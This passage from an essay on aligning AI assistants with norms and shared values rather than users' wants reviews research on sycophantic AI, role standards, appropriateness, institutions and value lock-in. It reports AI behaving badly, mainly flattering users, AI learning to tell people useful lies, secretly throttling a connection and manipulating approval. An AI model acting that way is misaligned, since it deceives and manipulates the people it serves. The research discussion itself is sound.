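| How far they felt in the right, flattering AI compared with unflattering | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality in both experiments. They trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects barely changed when the researchers allowed for age, personality or attitudes to AI. Developers who trained on these ratings would teach the AI to leave people surer of themselves and less ready to apologise.

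The smaller effects in the second experiment are probably the better guide to ordinary use, since those participants knew the quarrel and cared about it. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended after one conversation and didn't check whether anyone apologised. Nobody heard the other side of these real quarrels, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. And because everyone talked to either a flattering or an unflattering AI, the results can't show whether the flattering one made people worse than no advice would have, or whether the unflattering one made them better.

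### Losing other people's resistance

If Ruth snaps at her flatmate after a short night and then complains to a friend, the friend may point out that the flatmate was tired too. An assistant that only reassures her leaves this out. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI similarly mentioned the other person significantly less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. They had not planned this analysis, and it doesn't prove that the omission caused the unwillingness to apologise, but that is a plausible explanation.

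They also cite a survey in which 30 per cent of teenagers said they had had a serious conversation with an AI instead of a person. Hofmann and colleagues had already found that people who were alone were more likely to give in to desires they were resisting. These findings make it reasonable to worry about what happens when an assistant takes a friend's place. None of them shows that people who confide in assistants for years end up with less coherent wants.

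That further step is conjecture. If disapproval restrains people partly because it comes at once, as in the penalty example, Ruth might find her midnight wants harder to resist with a main confidant that never disapproved. If Don Ross is right that other people train a person to be predictable, she might also become less consistent from week to week. But her wants could just as well look more orderly, because an assistant that never brought up her flatmate, her mother or the next morning would leave her with fewer reasons to feel torn. A measure like Kanwal and Tran's could record that as an improvement.

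Not all resistance from other people is worth keeping. Family disapproval can keep someone in a miserable marriage, and a person whose friends mock her ambitions may do better with an encouraging assistant. An AI can also supply some resistance. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the unflattering version of the AI presented the other person's side to participants more often.

Researchers could study the effects of the loss over time by randomly assigning people to talk over their disputes for several months with a flattering assistant, a candid one or a friend, while another group manages as usual. They could then ask the other party to each dispute whether they ever received an apology. They could also give all participants the budget test, as in the proposed phone-lock experiment, to see whether a flattering assistant makes people's choices less consistent.

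## Aligning AI with norms and shared values instead of wants

An assistant that reminds Ruth that her flatmate was tired too isn't giving her what she wants at that moment, but most people would say it was doing its job. Several groups of AI researchers build on this thought, arguing that an AI can meet a standard of conduct even if nobody works out a consistent ranking of what its user wants.

Their proposals would handle some requests quite differently. Suppose that for two years Ruth's manager has asked her to take the minutes at their office's Friday meeting, and she resents it. On Thursday evening she tells her AI assistant to write to the manager that she has a dentist's appointment the next morning. She has no appointment, and if she misses the meeting, her colleague Omar will have to take the minutes.

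### Standards fitted to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as evidence about values and norms, not as the target of alignment. When people compare two answers to train an AI, they usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would like to receive. A rater might enjoy a flattering answer and still rate it lower because it is untrue. On this account, developers already train AI systems to meet standards for a role, though they describe this as matching preferences.

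The standards depend on what the system is for. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal for a general assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. If she can't compare two options, it helps her find out more and leaves the choice to her. It may put her values ahead of a passing request, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk her out of hurting someone in anger, and refuse to do the harm itself.

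They want the people affected to negotiate these standards, and they contrast this with adding up everyone's preferences. The usual argument for adding up comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the AI's scores must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi thought everyone's utility should have equal weight. Suppose that leaving the minutes with Ruth, rather than starting a rota, lowers her utility by 10 units a month and raises that of each of her four colleagues by 3. The net gain is 4 × 3 − 10 = 2, so an AI that maximised total utility would leave her with the minutes permanently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that one could justify to each person affected, and Ruth could reasonably reject this arrangement. They also doubt that anyone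 can compare utility between people without first making a moral judgement.

If people disagree about which standards an AI system should follow, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the standards people would agree to if they bargained. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could run its own system. Disagreement is more dangerous where a system does affect outsiders, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will agree on at least minimal safety rules for those cases. They expect people to find it easier to agree on rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome, which seems right.

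### Conduct without agreement on values

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) abandon the search for a shared goal and ask how people manage to live together despite disagreements that no argument would remove. They answer that courts, legislatures and customs contain conflict.

In their theory, a convention is behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before, such as answering the phone with "hello". A sanction is any expression of approval or disapproval. A norm is behaviour that people across a society conventionally encourage, or whose opposite they conventionally discourage, so it applies even between strangers. Ruth can learn a norm without breaking it, for example by hearing gossip about a colleague who skipped a meeting, but she can't change a norm alone. Among friends and family,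 what counts as appropriate depends more on their history with each other.

This theory doesn't require people to have coherent wants. Leibo and colleagues model a person as working out what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. In one of their examples, someone is choosing a holiday. Her health-conscious side ranks the beach above the mountains, her adventurous side ranks the mountains above a foreign city, and her intellectual side ranks the city above the beach. The seller in the money pump exploited circular preferences like these, but Leibo and colleagues don't find them mysterious. The options usually make one side of her dominant, and that side decides. If none is dominant, she may dither until a deadline forces her to choose. Leibo and colleagues compare the influences on one person to voters. The economist Kenneth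 Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once, and they see no reason why a single mind should do better.

Their theory also suggests how an AI could misread a community, because people usually mention only their first choice. Suppose half the office thinks Ruth should keep taking the minutes, the other half thinks nobody should take any, and everyone's second choice is a rota. An assistant that learned from office conversation would hear about both extremes but not the rota. Leibo and colleagues use this mechanism to explain polarisation among people, but it would also affect an AI that learned norms from talk.

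A sequel, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), rejects the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up agreeing. It compares this assumption to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. Its main example of the assumption is coherent extrapolated volition, although Yudkowsky allowed for wishes that never agree and specified that the AI should not act on them.

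Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles. An AI should know a good deal about the setting it works in. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI systems they use. The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. And users, app makers, platforms and regulators should share the decisions about what is appropriate, while the company that supplies the underlying model keeps basic safety limits in place. A comedy-writing assistant and an office helpdesk could then run on the same model and behave quite differently. A drawback of the first principle is that an assistant would have to know a lot about the people in its setting, and Leibo and colleagues accept that this would require strong privacy protection.

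### Aligning institutions at the same time

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI can do exactly what its operator intends and still do harm, because the operator's goals may conflict with other people's. Suppose an app's user wants to feel close to her friends. The app records this as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. By then, nobody is tracking whether she feels close to her friends. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value.

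Aligning AI with shared values requires a way to write those values down. A ranking of preferences can't record why someone holds them. A person who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in a ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Some developers give their AI written principles instead, but Edelman and colleagues think plain text leaves too much open to interpretation. They give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

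"Full-Stack Alignment: Co-Aligning AI and Institutions with Thick Models of Value" proposes models that would record people's reasons, show how values depend on each other and on shared norms, and separate values from addictions and passing fads. The paper compares such a model to a grammar, since it would limit what can count as a value without telling anyone which values to hold. If a user asked for help with her health, an AI assistant using such a model might find out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

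Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. They would separate Ruth's values from her compulsions by asking which changes in herself she would endorse on reflection. The proposal therefore depends on the kind of reflection that left Nadia and Tess with different lives. Zhi-Xuan and Franklin worked on both this proposal and the one about roles, so the two aren't independent support for the idea.

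### The excuse for Friday

None of these writers discusses an invented dentist's appointment, but their principles point to different replies.

An assistant built to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal would probably decline to write the excuse, because doing so would deceive the manager and pass the work to Omar. It wouldn't assume that Ruth wants to get out of the meeting for good just because she is fed up on Thursday. It could offer to help her ask for a rota, and would leave that decision to her.

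On Leibo and colleagues' account, the reply depends on the office and on whose assistant it is. If people there often invent small excuses and nobody minds, helping Ruth with one may be appropriate for an assistant on her own phone, but would be less appropriate for an assistant her employer provides. The assistant only has to find out what people in that setting accept, not what Ruth really wants.

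Edelman and colleagues would have the assistant find out why Ruth resents the task. She might hate taking notes, or she might mind that her manager never asks anyone else. If it is the second, a free Friday won't give her what she cares about, and the better response is to change how the office shares out such work. But this would give Ruth a conversation about fairness when she wanted an email by nine o'clock, and an app on her phone has little power over her office.

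The replies differ most if the whole office invents appointments and the manager doesn't know. The excuse is then fairly normal by local custom, but it probably isn't acceptable by negotiated standards, because the manager is one of the people affected and has never agreed to it.

### Unjust norms and a fixed floor

Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate behaviour can be bad, and give slavery as an example. They also cite Babcock and colleagues, who found that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to say yes. An assistant that learned the norms of an office where a woman is expected to take the minutes would learn to expect that of her too.

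Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that negotiation doesn't solve this problem. If the negotiators hold harmful values, the procedure may approve those values. Where bribery is normal, for instance, an AI fitted to local custom would help people pay bribes. They propose a floor that no community could vote away, which requires an AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, different groups could have assistants with different manners and different trade-offs between values.

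They want developers to test whether an AI meets the floor for accuracy, competence and honesty, using measures other than users' approval. Developers could measure accuracy with forecasting scores and competence with later results. To test honesty, developers could check whether the confidence an AI expresses matches the probabilities it computes internally.

The limits rule out certain actions, however good the results would be. Suppose the false excuse would score 9 for solving Ruth's problem, an honest request for a rota 6, and refusing to help 0. If dishonesty only took off 2 points, the excuse would still win by 7 to 6. If honesty is a limit, the excuse is ruled out and the assistant writes the honest request. Kazeev and Phan similarly allow an AI to write a persuasive sales pitch but not to invent a customer's testimonial. The same limit protects Ruth from her own assistant, which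 may not secretly slow her connection to get her to bed. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI judged only on results would learn to tell people useful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that they keep taking it.

The floor leaves much undecided. It would stop the assistant from lying about the minutes, but it wouldn't settle who should take them, and the manager could use an equally honest assistant to write Ruth a tactful email asking her to carry on. Local norms also affect how high the floor is. Kazeev and Phan accept that people would abandon an assistant that scolded them, so for now they would hold AI to a standard somewhat above local norms and raise that standard as institutions allow. The lawfulness they defend requires officials to apply rules predictably and to everyone, but an unjust law can be applied that way too.

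Kazeev and Phan's objection also applies less to negotiation than it seems to, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't mean a simple majority vote. They would sometimes give the people most exposed to harm more weight, or even a veto. For example, copyright holders could block an AI that reproduces their stories even if most users enjoyed it. But somebody has to decide who gets a veto and which objections are reasonable, so this procedure also depends on some fixed standards. The disagreement with Kazeev and Phan is mainly about how many standards to fix in advance.

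Leibo and colleagues rely on spreading power among many authorities so that no single group's norms take over. This would help Ruth if a union or a court disagreed with her office, but not if every authority assumed that women take the minutes.

### Assistants that hold norms in place

Any standard an assistant learns may go out of date, and the assistant may slow the change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for her assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes, their equations for each step are

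next V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

next M = M + λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record, w is how fast she learns from experience, and λ is how fast the record updates. Suppose conditions keep shifting by an amount v at each step. The record then ends up trailing her by v/λ, and she ends up trailing conditions by

v(1 + α/λ)/w

For example, suppose w is 0.1 and the attitude to late-night work messages that would serve Ruth best shifts by 0.1 points a week on a 100-point scale.

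| Ruth's assistant | α | λ | How far she trails conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1 point |
| Updates its record slowly | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 points |
| Updates its record quickly | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 points |

With the slow assistant, she falls five times as far behind as she would alone, even though the assistant is only meant to reflect her values. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. They also describe "trust traps", in which a user and an assistant that are out of date in the same way keep relying on each other. This happens because people in the model use an assistant more when its record matches their own values, whether or not those values suit current conditions. They conclude that an assistant should adapt how strongly it holds to its record.

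The model's results depend on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their own past, but real assistants may pull them elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. This is good evidence that AI can change people's minds, but in this case it moved them away from views they already held.

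Keeping up with conditions isn't always an improvement either. If Ruth's office starts to expect replies at midnight, E moves towards that, and under the model she falls behind if she refuses. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims, and that resisting a social change can be a moral necessity.

Leibo and colleagues already want AI to adapt continually, which would deal with the slow record. But the AI would learn from the approval of people whom assistants had influenced, and a powerful AI might manipulate that approval on purpose. They answer that designers should build decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, without saying how.

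### When a standard doesn't rank the options

A role can also involve two duties at once, with no rule for which matters more. Ruth can't rank the job against her mother, but she isn't indifferent between them either, so philosophers would call her options incommensurable. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise such cases.

Suppose the assistant has two plans for the minutes. Handing them to Omar now scores 8 for Ruth and 3 for Omar, who is studying for exams. Leaving them with Ruth until the summer scores 3 for her and 8 for him. With equal weights, both plans total 11. If Ruth's score for the first plan rises to 8.1, the assistant chooses that plan at once. A person who found the choice hard would find it just as hard after so small a change. The assistant could instead list every plan that no other plan beats on both counts.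 That list would include both plans, but the same method would also fail to settle some very easy choices. In Wang's example, it would list both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake scores higher on taste.

Engineers already make such trade-offs by choosing weights. Wang describes self-driving cars whose planning software combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one score. The engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, and nobody claims the final weights reflect a considered judgement about how to distribute risk.

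Wang thinks designers may be able to get AI to recognise hard choices, but resolving them is more difficult. A person can often think about a hard choice until she comes to prefer one option. An AI would have to change its own objectives to do the same, and people may have good reasons not to allow that.

Wang writes about optimisers, not role standards, but an assistant that must serve Ruth and respect Omar faces the same difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the assistant admit that the choice is hard and leave it to the user. That works well when Ruth is choosing between the city and her mother, but less well for the minutes, because it gives Ruth the final say over Omar's time. A car about to brake also has no time to ask anyone. Wang treats advanced language models separately because they can at least say that a choice is hard.

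### Where the norms come from

People's wants influence the standards they negotiate, including wants that change with the day or hour. If the resulting norms only reproduced the conflicts among those wants across a whole society, aligning AI with norms would be no easier than aligning it with wants.

Norms and shared values may do somewhat better, because a standard for assistants draws on only some of people's wants. Ruth can be torn about her bedtime and still be certain that she doesn't want her assistant to lie to her. Questions about how an assistant should behave might get steadier answers than questions about what she would like tonight. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both kinds of question several times. Steady answers wouldn't guarantee agreement, though. Truthfulness was the most common request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey, but people meant different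 things by it. And when developers fall back on what people would agree to, somebody has to predict it, which is no easier than predicting what Ruth would want after a month's thought.

Leibo and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty because they don't require people to agree inwardly. Someone may obey a rule because she accepts the court's authority, fears the police, benefits from the rule or has always followed it. A norm can therefore stay stable even when the wants of the people who follow it change. But an assistant that learns from approval still needs a way to determine whose approval counts, since Ruth's friends might laugh at the dentist story and her manager would not.

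Norms also need institutions that can enforce and revise them. If Durkheim was right about limits, a standard for AI will hold only if people accept it as just. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that fair standards would require democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI and better ways for ordinary people to make their interests known. Edelman and colleagues observe that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. Meanwhile, companies write many of the standards themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how the company's models should behave.

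Ruth's assistant could still use a standard to decide what to do at 11:20 without settling what she wants. For example, the rule might be that a lock she has set stays on until she has waited ten minutes and asked again. The assistant could follow this rule every night, however she felt. But somebody would have to choose the length of the wait, and their own wants would influence that choice.
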